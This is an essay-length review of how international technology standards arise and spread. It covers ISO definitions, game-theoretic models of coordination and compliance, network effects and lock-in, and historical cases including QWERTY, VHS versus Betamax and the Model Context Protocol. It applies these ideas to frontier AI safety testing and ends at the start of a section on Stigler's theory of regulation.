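# How International Technology Standards Emerge and Spread: Demand for and Supply of Regulatory Rules

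## What standards are and which problems they solve

A technical standard is a documented rule or specification for repeated use. Some standards fix dimensions, such as those of a shipping container or a bank card. Others set out how to test a product or how a company should organise its work. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires them, and most people notice them only when two of them fail to match. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews came from Philadelphia, Washington and New York, but many of them stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. *Standards for global markets*, by the political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2010), points out that Baltimore did have standards, but they were local.

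For most of the twentieth century, countries normally wrote product standards separately, each for its own market. They still wrote the vast majority of new standards this way in the mid-1980s, but by 2010 the committees of international organisations were drafting most of them. This was partly because tariffs had fallen, which let exporters see how much mismatched rules cost them. One estimate from the late 1990s put the sales that the United States lost because of mismatched rules at $20 billion to $40 billion.

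Scholars disagree about how a rule spreads from one committee, company or government to the rest of the world. Governments now face the same question over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models those are changes quickly, so a rule for frontier AI has to remain applicable as new models replace old ones.

Three organisations write most formal international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a Geneva-based network of national standards bodies, one per country. It covers nearly every field outside electrical engineering and telecommunications. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and runs a joint committee with ISO on information technology. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) covers telecommunications. It descends from the International Telegraphic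 Union of 1865, which Thompson and Snidal list among the nineteenth-century unions that states founded to settle technical matters.

### What counts as a standard

The official definition of a standard is narrow. ISO/IEC Guide 2 (2004), a vocabulary still in force, defines it as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The document must provide "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for common and repeated use, and must aim at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". Consensus here is weaker than unanimity. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* explains that it means no important interest keeps opposing the document on a matter of substance after a process that tried to take every view into account.

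In their 2011 book on global rule-making, Büthe and Mattli define international standards more broadly, as rules "established by expert bodies" that prescribe, in law or only in fact, "the quality or performance of a given practice, procedure, or product". Roberts and Ziosi quote this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* but do not adopt it, because it includes the output of business consortia and open-source communities and so covers too many kinds of document for their purpose.

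An ISO text on quality management is a standard under both definitions. A file format that one company designed and everybody now uses doesn't meet the Guide 2 definition, because no recognised body approved it, but it meets the broader one because it governs in practice. If the company later takes the format through an ISO committee, it meets both, even if the specification is unchanged. An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. Such a framework doesn't meet the Guide 2 definition, and it fits the broader one only with some stretching while the developer is the only firm that follows it. It fits much more comfortably once other developers treat it as the expected practice.

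ISO applies the word "standard" broadly. Its page for consumers accepts that businesses write standards for their own internal use and that consortia write them to meet a market need. An earlier ISO brochure, *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), grants that such documents may be perfectly valid for their purpose but maintains that they lack the attributes of formal international standards. The broad sense is more useful for studying how rules spread, because a theory limited to approved documents would miss most of a rule's early development. A specification that dominates through use, without formal approval by a standards body or government, is a de facto standard.

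### Standards, regulations and norms

A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes or adopts and that legally binds those it covers. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, calls a document a "technical regulation" if compliance is mandatory and a "standard" if it is not. Under ISO/IEC Guide 2, a standard may be mandatory or voluntary. Guide 2 also requires consensus, which the treaty does not, so a document that a recognised body approved by a bare majority could be a standard under the treaty but not under Guide 2.

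ISO's consumer page describes three ways legislators can use standards in law. A law may cite a particular dated edition. It may instead cite the latest edition, in which case a committee that revises the standard also changes what the law requires. Or it may grant a presumption of compliance to products that meet a listed standard, while still letting producers prove compliance in another way. The European Union is using this third approach for its AI Act, with standards that European standards bodies are writing.

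A standard can be hard to refuse even when no law requires it. A shop that sells a gas stove without a common safety feature risks a lawsuit, so it stocks stoves that comply, whether or not its customers have heard of the standard. Protectionists have used voluntary standards against imports. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese consumer-safety association set design requirements for a safety seal that no foreign ski met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli report that foreign makers had no seat on the committee, and that the association withdrew the standard under American and European pressure only when the season's sales were effectively over.

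Like standards, social norms guide conduct without legal force, but they are less explicit. Engineers at an AI company may share a norm that they should test a model carefully before release. A standard would be a document that lists the tests, the thresholds and the person who signs off, and an outsider could check whether the company followed it.

What the outsider checks depends on whether the standard covers a product or a management process. A product standard specifies the design or performance of a good, while a management-process standard specifies how an organisation goes about producing it. The best-known process standard is ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 is its counterpart for organisations that develop or use AI. Process standards are attractive where the product changes every few months, because the company need not start again with each new version. However,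 a certificate of good process is indirect evidence about the product. It can show that a developer assesses risks in an orderly way, but not whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Four origins

Büthe and Mattli identify four ways in which product standards come about.

A public agency with exclusive authority may hear from outsiders, write the specification itself, and impose it as a regulation or as a condition of public purchasing.

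Agencies compete for users when they have written rival specifications and none has exclusive authority. An agency that controls entry to the most desirable market has a large advantage, because producers often prefer to build one version for the whole world.

Private firms, alone or in small groups, may also develop competing specifications and let the market choose. Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc became de facto standards this way. In AI, the software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch have a similar history.

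Finally, interested parties may cooperate in a private organisation that everyone accepts as the proper forum, where committees of experts draft a text and a supermajority approves it. ISO and IEC work this way, and in most industries it is the most important route. Büthe and Mattli put the two bodies' joint share of international product standards at about 80 percent, and a year later at 85 percent in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). There they also explain that governments accepted this arrangement because common rules help trade and regulators often lack the expertise and staff to write technical rules themselves.

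The categories are ideal types, and several hybrids already exist in AI. Roberts and Ziosi cite guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry consortium), benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons, and technical work by government AI safety institutes. None of these is a formal standard, but they often serve the same function. A specification can also start in a consortium and move to an international committee once it has proved successful.

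### Abbott and Snidal's typology

Whether anyone will follow a standard depends on the problem it addresses more than on who wrote it. The usual starting point for classifying these problems is the typology in *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2000), which is based on externalities. An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others that the party neither pays for nor is paid for.

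One axis of the typology is the incentive structure. With a network externality, each person who adopts something makes it more valuable to the other adopters, as with telephones. With a negative externality, one party's conduct burdens others, as with pollution. Abbott and Snidal model the network case as a coordination game and the negative case as a prisoner's dilemma. The other axis is whether the effect travels through a physical or technological medium or through public policy, when one government's laws affect people elsewhere. The table gives the four combinations, with names and AI examples that mostly follow Roberts and Ziosi.

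| | Physical or technological effects | Effects of public policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Network externality** | Technological interconnectivity: railway gauges; for AI, moving data and models between cloud services | Transactional interconnectivity: common contracts and procedures; for AI, standard licences for sharing models |
| **Negative externality** | Physical externalities: pollution; for AI, the functional safety of systems | Policy externalities: one country's rules burden or undercut another's; for AI, governance frameworks that several jurisdictions can use |

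The example in the top right cell fits least well, because a model licence is a private contract. Two customs offices that agree to accept the same form would be a clearer example. The bottom right cell matters a good deal for AI. If one government relaxes its oversight to attract AI companies, others come under pressure to do the same, and all of them may end up with weaker rules than they wanted, even though no physical harm has crossed a border.

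Abbott and Snidal use the cells to explain which institutions take charge. The mix of private and public governance, and the choice between national, regional and global bodies, should depend on each institution's interests and competence and on how widely the problem extends.

### Two games

Simple arithmetic shows why some standards sustain themselves and others do not. Suppose two firms must each choose format A or format B, and each cares only about matching the other. In each cell, the first number is Firm 1's payoff and the second is Firm 2's.

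| Coordination game | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Firm 2 uses A, Firm 1 gets 2 from A and 0 from B, so it uses A. Firm 2 likewise uses A if Firm 1 does. When both use A, neither gains by switching alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Both using B is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the firms reach.

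A standard can fill that gap. Let *p* be Firm 1's estimate of the probability that Firm 2 will use A. Using A is then worth 2*p* on average and using B is worth 2(1 − *p*), so Firm 1 should use A whenever *p* is above one half. A published standard only has to push expectations past that point, after which each firm complies out of self-interest. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer similarly argue that when states face a plain coordination game, a focal point (an option that everyone expects everyone else to pick) is enough to generate compliance.

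The firms may still disagree over which format to choose. If the payoffs are instead 3 for Firm 1 and 1 for Firm 2 when both use A, and the reverse when both use B, each firm will push for the format that gives it 3. But once A has become the standard, Firm 2 gets 1 by adopting it and 0 by holding out, so it complies even though it would have preferred B.

Now suppose the rule restrains conduct. Each firm can comply, for example by paying for a chimney filter, or ignore the rule and pollute its neighbour's air.

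| Prisoner's dilemma | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm 1 ignores the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm 2 complies, Firm 1 gets 3 by complying and 4 by ignoring the rule. If Firm 2 ignores it, Firm 1 gets 0 by complying and 1 by ignoring it. Ignoring the rule is better either way, and Firm 2 reasons the same way, so both ignore it and get 1 when both could have had 3. Publishing a standard does not help, because each firm already knows what the good outcome is and would still gain by ignoring the rule if it were confident that the other would comply.

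Firms will comply only if something changes the payoffs. Suppose an inspector catches a violation with probability *q* and imposes a fine *f*. Breaking the rule then costs a firm *qf* on average. Since breaking it gains the firm exactly 1 whatever the other firm does, the firm does better by complying once *qf* exceeds 1. The fine must therefore exceed 1 if detection is certain, or 4 if the inspector catches one violation in four. A reward worth more than 1 that only compliers can get, such as a certificate that brings in customers, has the same effect.

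The firms can keep each other compliant without an inspector if they expect to meet repeatedly. Each can threaten to stop complying for good once the other cheats. A firm that cheats then gains 1 today but loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat works if a firm values next round's earnings at one third or more of today's, but only if each firm can see what the other did.

The two games correspond to two kinds of standard. A compatibility standard becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A harm-limiting standard restrains conduct that burdens others, so each party benefits if the others comply while it does not. Safety standards can be of either kind. Fire-hose couplings, for example, exist to save lives, but their standard is a compatibility standard because no fire brigade gains by using a different size from the others.

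### Cihon's application to AI

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, applies this analysis to AI. He calls the two kinds "network standards" and "enforced standards", and he replaces Abbott and Snidal's distinction between physical and policy effects with one between products and processes. Wi-Fi protocols are network standards for a product. ISO 9001 is a network standard for a process, since it lets a buyer on another continent trust a supplier's consistency. Sustainable-forestry labels on paper are enforced standards for a product, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, is an enforced standard for a process.

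Cihon's most important claim is that the further a regulated activity is from ordinary market transactions, the harder it is to give anyone an incentive to follow a standard without outside intervention. Customers return a router that will not connect. They cannot see a factory's emissions, but they can ask for a certificate. When a laboratory runs an experiment on an unreleased model, there is no customer. Cihon concluded that an enforced process standard for safety in basic AI research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community.

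In 2017, firms in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, an environmental standard. Certification could cost upwards of $100,000 per facility, but firms sought it largely because it improved their standing with environmental regulators. Companies will therefore pay to restrain themselves if someone whose opinion matters to them is watching. Cihon acknowledges that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems it addresses, and he expects AI standards to be a partial remedy too.

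Later evidence mostly supports Cihon. From 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi report low adoption of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. They add a reason he did not give. In many industries a few dominant buyers can force a standard on their suppliers, but AI developers sell general-purpose models to every sector, so no group of buyers has that power over them. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, find that standards for machine-learning methods, data interchange and interoperability encourage corporate investment in AI, while frameworks on societal and privacy concerns discourage it. This is consistent with compatibility standards benefiting their adopters and harm-limiting standards burdening them. The evidence is indirect, however, because investment is not compliance. A rule that protects outsiders may also be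 worth having even if it reduces investment.

Governments' behaviour on AI standards fits the typology less well. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) reports that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, but that governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The typology suggests that ethical standards are prisoner's dilemmas in which each state hopes to free-ride. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for AI regulation, interprets the same research differently, saying that countries appear to want different ethical standards. If so, the problem is neither of the two games, because both assume an outcome that every party prefers to going its own way, and here there may be none. One test of the two explanations is what a government would do if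 the others' compliance were guaranteed. A free-rider would welcome the rule and quietly break it, while a government with different values would still object to the text.

### Cases that mix both kinds

A standard can fit more than one category because the incentives to follow it can differ from case to case. Cihon classifies ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, as a network standard because firms adopt it as good practice and their customers like to see it. Roberts and Ziosi classify it under physical externalities. Both are reasonable. A cloud company protects its clients' data because the clients would otherwise leave. But if thieves copy a dangerous AI model, much of the harm falls on people who were never the developer's customers, so the developer has less reason to spend enough on preventing the theft.

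A shared test protocol for dangerous capabilities, such as a common procedure for measuring how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, involves both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma. The coordination problem exists because developers and governments all gain if results are comparable and nobody has to repeat a test in a slightly different form. The prisoner's dilemma arises because a thorough test is expensive and may produce a result that delays a release, so each developer would prefer its rivals to test thoroughly while it tests lightly.

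The combination adds a bonus to the prisoner's dilemma above. Compliance means testing thoroughly, and each developer gets an extra 2 if its results match the other's. If outsiders cannot tell a thorough test from a light one, both developers get the bonus whatever they do. Adding 2 to every payoff doesn't change which choice is better for either developer, so both test lightly and publish under the same heading. The common protocol then makes the testing look better than it is.

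If outsiders can tell whether tests were thorough, and treat results as comparable only when both were, two developers that test thoroughly now get 5 each. A developer that tests lightly while its rival tests thoroughly still gets 4, so it does better to be thorough. Light testing by both, at 1 each, remains an equilibrium because a developer that tests thoroughly while its rival doesn't gets 0. The dilemma has become a coordination problem, in which each developer will test thoroughly if it expects the other to. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example suggests that a protocol's rules on disclosure and outside access may matter as much as the choice of test questions.

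Agreement on a common test does not guarantee that regulators will use it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expresses hope that economic and security incentives will draw governments towards a targeted consensus on both technical and regulatory interoperability, and suggests that countries good at arranging mutual recognition could gain influence. Car safety is a discouraging precedent. In June 2004, American and European participants agreed on a common crash-test dummy for side impacts. When Büthe and Mattli wrote about it six years later, American and European regulators were still using different dummies, and manufacturers were still running at least two sets of tests. A likely reason is that manufacturers bore the cost of the mismatch, whereas regulators would have borne part of the adjustment cost, the expense of moving from present practice to a new standard.

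## Standards chosen by markets

Buyers can settle on a common specification without a committee. A compatibility standard becomes more valuable as more people use it, so each purchase changes what the next buyer will want. Economists worked out the basic theory in the 1980s, but they still disagree about how often markets settle on the wrong standard.

### Network effects and expectations

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives several reasons why a product gains value as more people use it. The benefit is direct with telephones but indirect with personal computers, because programmers write more software for a machine that many people own. A common make of car is easier to repair, because more mechanics know it. Sometimes the network includes other companies' customers. All brands of stereo shared one network because any stereo could play any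 stereo record, but the makers of quadraphonic sound used incompatible discs, which split their buyers into several networks.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer apart from its network, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects it to have, and *v*(*y*) is the value of a network of that size. Buyers have to guess *y* because other people are still deciding. Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which these guesses are correct.

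Suppose two firms sell incompatible products that are otherwise identical and cost the same to make. In the model's units, firm 1's price and sales each exceed firm 2's by *v*(*y*₁) − *v*(*y*₂), the difference in value between the networks that buyers expect the two firms to have. A firm that buyers expect to dominate can therefore charge more and still sell more, which makes the expectation come true. The same products and costs may allow several such outcomes, and buyers' initial expectations alone determine which one occurs.

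### A worked example

Suppose technology A is worth 10 to someone who uses it alone and technology B is worth 12, and each gains 1 in value for every ten people who use it. Sixty people use A and twenty use B. The table shows what each technology is worth to a newcomer, ignoring the small effect of the newcomer's own use.

| Users on A | Users on B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
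| 80 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 0 | 80 | 10 | 20 |

With 60 users on A and 20 on B, the newcomer chooses A, although B is the better technology. Anyone who considers only present users will also choose A as long as it leads by more than 20 users. B's existing users get a benefit of 14 and would get 16 from A, so they leave too if switching is easy. Each departure makes B worse for those who remain, which pushes more of them towards A in a process called tipping.

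When all 80 people use A, each gets 18, and a person who switched back to B alone would get 12. The loss from choosing B has grown from 2 to 6. Everyone would get 20 if all 80 used B, but nobody can reach that outcome by switching alone, a situation economists call lock-in.

The example starts with A already ahead. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how chance alone can create such a lead. In a version of its model adapted to these numbers, half of all newcomers value A at 12 and B at 10 when used alone, the other half have the opposite tastes, and they arrive in random order. At first everyone chooses their favourite. Once one technology leads by more than 20 users, even newcomers whose favourite is the other one choose the leader, so its lead can only grow.

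One technology is certain to gain a lead of that size eventually (after about 440 arrivals on average, with these numbers), and each has the same chance of getting it. An observer who knew everything about the technologies and the buyers' tastes could predict that one would take the market, but not which one.

### What could move the users to B

An announcement might shift the market to B. Suppose 80 more people are about to choose. If they all expect one another to join B, it will have 100 users and be worth 22, against 16 for A, so they are right to join B. If they all expect A to win, it will have 140 users and be worth 24, against 14 for B, so they are right to join A. B's maker therefore gains a great deal from a credible claim that B is about to win. An announcement can also stall a market. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites evidence that the advance announcement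 of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD.

B's maker could also pay people to join. If newcomers consider only the current users, the first one needs a payment of 2 to be indifferent between the technologies. The next needs 1.90, because the first recruit has made B slightly more attractive, and so on. After twenty recruits, at a total cost of about 21, B matches A and needs almost no further help. The subsidy works less well if A's maker also starts paying people. Halaburda and Yehezkel (2012) study this problem for platforms that serve both buyers and sellers, where the platform that people expect to lose must set its prices to overcome that expectation.

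A converter, which lets users of one technology reach the other's network, is often cheaper. With a perfect converter, someone who joins B gets 12 plus the benefit of all 80 users, for a total of 20. A converter that passed on slightly more than a third of the value of A's network would be enough. The obstacle is usually the owner of the larger network. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo games, and how Nintendo blocked the converter by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip.

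Katz and Shapiro's model explains that behaviour. Firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would make society better off, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Farrell and Klemperer, who surveyed the later literature, conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, and they favour public policy that encourages compatibility. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) points out, however, that users with different tastes benefit from variety and may prefer competing standards to one that a monopolist owns. Splitting is wasteful mainly when network effects are strong, tastes are similar, and past spending makes switching difficult.

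The most obvious remedy is for the 80 users to meet and agree to move to B, since they would all be better off there, but they may not need to. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry cannot get trapped in an inferior standard if its firms have identical preferences and complete information. Suppose the users decide one after another. The last one will join B if the other 79 have, since that gives 20 instead of 10. The second-last knows this and will join if the first 78 have, and so on back to the first user, who can safely join B before anyone else has.

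The chain breaks if the first user is unsure whether the others prefer B, which can lead to what Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. Agreeing on which standard to adopt may not be enough either, because adopters also have to get their timing right. Ostrovsky and Schwarz show that when random delays affect adoption dates, firms may pass over a standard they all prefer for a worse one that is less sensitive to timing.

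### Committees and market races

In most real contests the participants also want different standards. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of settling the disagreement. In a market race, either firm can commit irrevocably to its own format and hope the other follows. In a committee, the firms talk before either commits. The paper finds that the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

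A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Each of the two firms again gets 3 if both adopt its own format, 1 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if their formats don't match. Each round of delay reduces the eventual payoff by 10 percent.

In the race, each firm wants to commit only if the other waits. In equilibrium, each commits with a probability of about 68 percent per round, which leaves the other indifferent between committing and waiting. The race usually ends within two rounds, but slightly more than half the time it ends with the firms committed to different formats. Each firm's expected payoff is about 0.96.

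In the committee, each firm holds out for its own format until one concedes. If both concede at once, a coin toss decides which format they adopt. In equilibrium, each firm concedes with a probability of about 5 percent per round. They always agree eventually, but it takes ten rounds on average, and each firm's expected payoff is about 1.05.

The committee does slightly better, but both procedures do worse than a coin toss at the start, which would have given each firm an expected payoff of 2. A dominant customer or a government could impose a decision just as quickly, although Farrell and Simcoe warn that such a "dictator" may not be benevolent or able to spot the best technology. Some of the committee's delay may be useful. In a separate model of committee bargaining, Farrell and Simcoe show that holding out can select the technically best proposal, but the delays are long when firms have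 a vested interest in their own designs.

Farrell and Saloner found that a hybrid works better still, in which firms negotiate but either may break off and commit on its own. The possibility of a walkout ends some stalemates. Van Wegberg (2003) similarly argues that competition between rival standards coalitions may harm compatibility but also discourages delaying tactics inside each one. Farrell and Simcoe report that delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, grew as the internet became a commercial platform and firms had more at stake. This fits the theory, but they find little systematic evidence on how committees compare with races.

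### The QWERTY dispute

Whether markets often choose badly is harder to establish than whether they can. The usual example is the keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made an argument that comes down to five premises:

1. Typists and typewriters depend on each other. Offices buy the keyboard that typists know, and typists learn the keyboard that offices own.
2. These choices reinforce each other, so the market tends towards a single layout.
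3. Retraining is expensive, so the choice is hard to reverse.
4. QWERTY gained its lead in the nineteenth century for reasons that no longer matter, such as keeping the type bars of early machines from jamming.
5. A better layout exists. August Dvorak patented one in 1936, and US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within about ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) mainly disputed the claim that Dvorak's layout is better than QWERTY. They considered the Navy tests badly designed and suspected that Dvorak, a naval officer at the time, was involved in them. A 1956 test for the US government found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout had no advantage over giving them more practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that QWERTY had won by accident, since it had competed with many other keyboards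 in shops and in public typing contests.

The ten-day figure weakens David's argument even if it is correct. An employer that could recover the cost so quickly could retrain its own typists, convert its own machines and keep the gain without anyone else switching. Large employers did not do this, which suggests that the gain was smaller than the Navy thought.

Liebowitz and Margolis conclude more generally, in Farrell and Simcoe's summary, that a market will usually end up with the best technology on offer if users gain more from changing than the change costs them. In the worked example, once all 80 people use A, a joint move to B is worth 2 to each of them. If switching costs each person 3, they should stay with A, although B is better. Someone who alleges inefficient lock-in therefore has to show that the gain exceeds the switching cost, and that nobody could have profited by organising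 the move.

QWERTY doesn't clearly pass that test, so it is weak evidence for harmful lock-in. This doesn't undermine the models of Arthur and of Farrell and Saloner, which show only that such lock-in can happen. Finding out how often it happens would require cases in which a technology gained an early lead by chance and the difference in quality was clear. Farrell and Simcoe note that such natural experiments are hard to find.

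### VHS and Betamax

Much better figures exist for the contest between home video recorder formats. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and JVC launched the incompatible VHS format in 1976. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Betamax still accounted for about 56 percent of production in 1977. Its share fell to about 40 percent in 1978, 20 percent in 1984 and 8 percent in 1985. In 1988 Sony began making VHS machines as well.

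Betamax had the home market to itself for a year, but this early lead was not enough because its users were few compared with the millions who had yet to buy a recorder. JVC won the support of its parent company Matsushita and of most distributors in Japan, the United States and Europe. JVC's first tapes also ran for two hours, while Sony's one-hour tapes were too short for most films. Network effects became more important in the 1980s, as video rental spread and shops had reason to stock the more common format. Betamax's share fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a single year, which looks like tipping.

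Hart (2009), in *Technology Standards*, calls VHS the technologically inferior format, but adds that its victory probably reflected consumers' preference for a cheaper machine with a good enough picture. If so, the market did not make a mistake, because buyers cared about more than picture quality. Hart argues that Blu-ray's later victory over HD-DVD showed only that producers and consumers had come to think it was the sole viable choice in the long run, not that it was better. This explanation is much closer to Katz and Shapiro's self-fulfilling expectations.

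Some standards contests end without a single winner. *Waging a Standards War*, a chapter of *Information Rules*, lists a truce and a duopoly as alternatives to a fight to the death. The makers of 56K modems agreed on a compromise protocol that combined elements of both technologies, though Farrell and Simcoe cite research suggesting that consumers had put off buying during the contest.

### The Model Context Protocol

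In a recent contest of this kind in AI, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) quickly won. AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a database. Before 2024, developers generally had to write a separate connection for each pair of model and tool. MCP replaces these with one common format. Connecting 5 models to 100 tools would require 500 pieces of software with separate connections, but only 105 if each model and each tool supports MCP.

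David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in the summer of 2024. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024, and *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gave the fragmentation of existing connections as the reason. Rivals then adopted it. By 9 December 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2025), OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported MCP, and there were 10,000 active servers, the programs that offer a tool or data source through it.

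On the same day, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, but MCP's existing maintainers kept control of its technical direction.

Use grew much faster after that, and MCP is now the de facto standard for connecting models to tools. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Requests are a measure closer to actual use, and *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' requests to tools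 through MCP in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. By October the foundation had 305 members, including the Chinese company Ant Group and the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Much of this fits the theory. Each new server makes MCP more useful to the companies that build AI models, and each new model that supports MCP gives developers more reason to write servers. Katz and Shapiro would expect a firm with a small network to favour compatibility, and in 2024 Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

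They would also expect the firm with the largest network to resist a shared format, but OpenAI did not. One possible reason is that its advantage lay in its users, while tools were still available to everyone, so supporting MCP gave ChatGPT thousands of tools with little effort. If this is right, OpenAI should become less willing to support shared formats wherever it builds up tools that only ChatGPT can use.

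Anthropic's main rivals had adopted MCP before the company donated it to a foundation, so no committee selected it. Farrell and Simcoe explain that the owner of a platform may hand a technology to a standards organisation to reassure others that its terms will not change later, as Xerox did with the Ethernet networking protocol. Anthropic similarly described the donation as a way to keep MCP neutral and open. The maintainers stayed the same, so the donation offers reassurance about ownership more than about day-to-day technical influence.

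MCP provides little evidence on lock-in. In July 2026 its maintainers made what Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls its biggest update since launch. Servers no longer have to keep data from earlier requests, so any available machine can handle the next one. Evidently a dominant standard can still change a good deal when one group maintains it and users can easily update their software. But the update changed MCP itself, so it doesn't show whether a rival could replace it. MCP would be locked in if a clearly better rival failed to displace it even though switching was worthwhile, and no such rival has appeared.

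Agents also need a way to work with one another, which MCP was not designed to provide. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in April 2025, and IBM had a competing protocol. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports that IBM's protocol merged into A2A by August, and that more than 150 organisations now support the combined version. The theory would predict such a quick merger where network effects are strong and neither side has many users to lose. A2A and MCP coexist because they do different jobs.

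### Why safety tests do not spread this way

The market has made MCP safer in some respects. Early versions ran on a user's computer with few controls, and companies would not give agents that used them access to medical records or customer data. AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* describes how Microsoft responded by building in authentication and Salesforce by adding a list that lets administrators decide which servers their staff may use. Both companies had a commercial reason to act, because the customers who wanted protection were the ones a leak would harm.

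Tests for dangerous capabilities lack such customers, because they mostly protect people who will never buy the model. Adopting MCP gives a developer access to thousands of tools, while thorough testing mostly adds expense and delay.

Competition between two such tests could make matters worse. Suppose one takes a week, while the other takes two months and would prevent far more harm. The values of 10 and 12 in the worked example include only what the adopter receives, not harm to outsiders, so the quick test looks better to a developer even though the thorough one is better for the public. Network effects would then reinforce that choice. Once most developers publish results from the quick test, a developer that uses only the thorough one can't compare its results with theirs.

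Winn's *Globalization and Standards* described a version of this problem in information technology well before the current AI industry existed. Industry consortia often produce standards sooner, and their standards may be cheaper to adopt if they leave others to bear the social costs. That lower cost helps a standard win in the market.

MCP's success is therefore a poor guide to whether a common safety test will spread. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* separates technical interoperability, in which systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, in which different authorities' rules are consistent. Companies built the technical kind for AI agents in about a year because each company gained from it directly. A thorough safety test would spread in the same way only if someone developers cannot ignore, such as a large customer, an insurer or a government, insisted on it.

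## Who demands regulation, and why

Governments seldom require something like a thorough safety test unless someone has pressed them to. Demand for a rule means that firms, publics or governments want it and are able to press for it. Many people who would gain from a rule never ask for one, so a theory of demand has to explain who asks and why others don't.

### Stigler's argument

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. Economists had long assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public from market failures.

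He starts from the government's power to coerce people by taxing them or forbidding them to trade, which no firm may lawfully do. An industry can benefit from that power through subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and price-fixing.

Limits on new competitors are usually worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Refiners would have found half as much in cash just as attractive if they had not had to share it with newcomers. Regulators could also be diligent in keeping newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

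Consumers greatly outnumber firms and could vote such schemes down, but they seldom do. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million customers $10 a year and passes the $100 million to ten firms. A customer who spends an evening studying the rule loses time worth more than $10, while each firm can profitably spend millions defending it. Both groups have free riders, who benefit from a campaign without contributing to it, but ten firms can deal with them much more easily than 10 million customers can.

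Politicians need votes and money, and organised industries can supply both. A representative who denies favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the voters who benefit barely notice, since they vote rarely and on many issues at once. In Stigler's account, large industries don't always get what they want. Small firms often do better in politics than in the market, because they have votes too. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil consumption, and larger refiners received a smaller percentage.

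### Trucks and barbers

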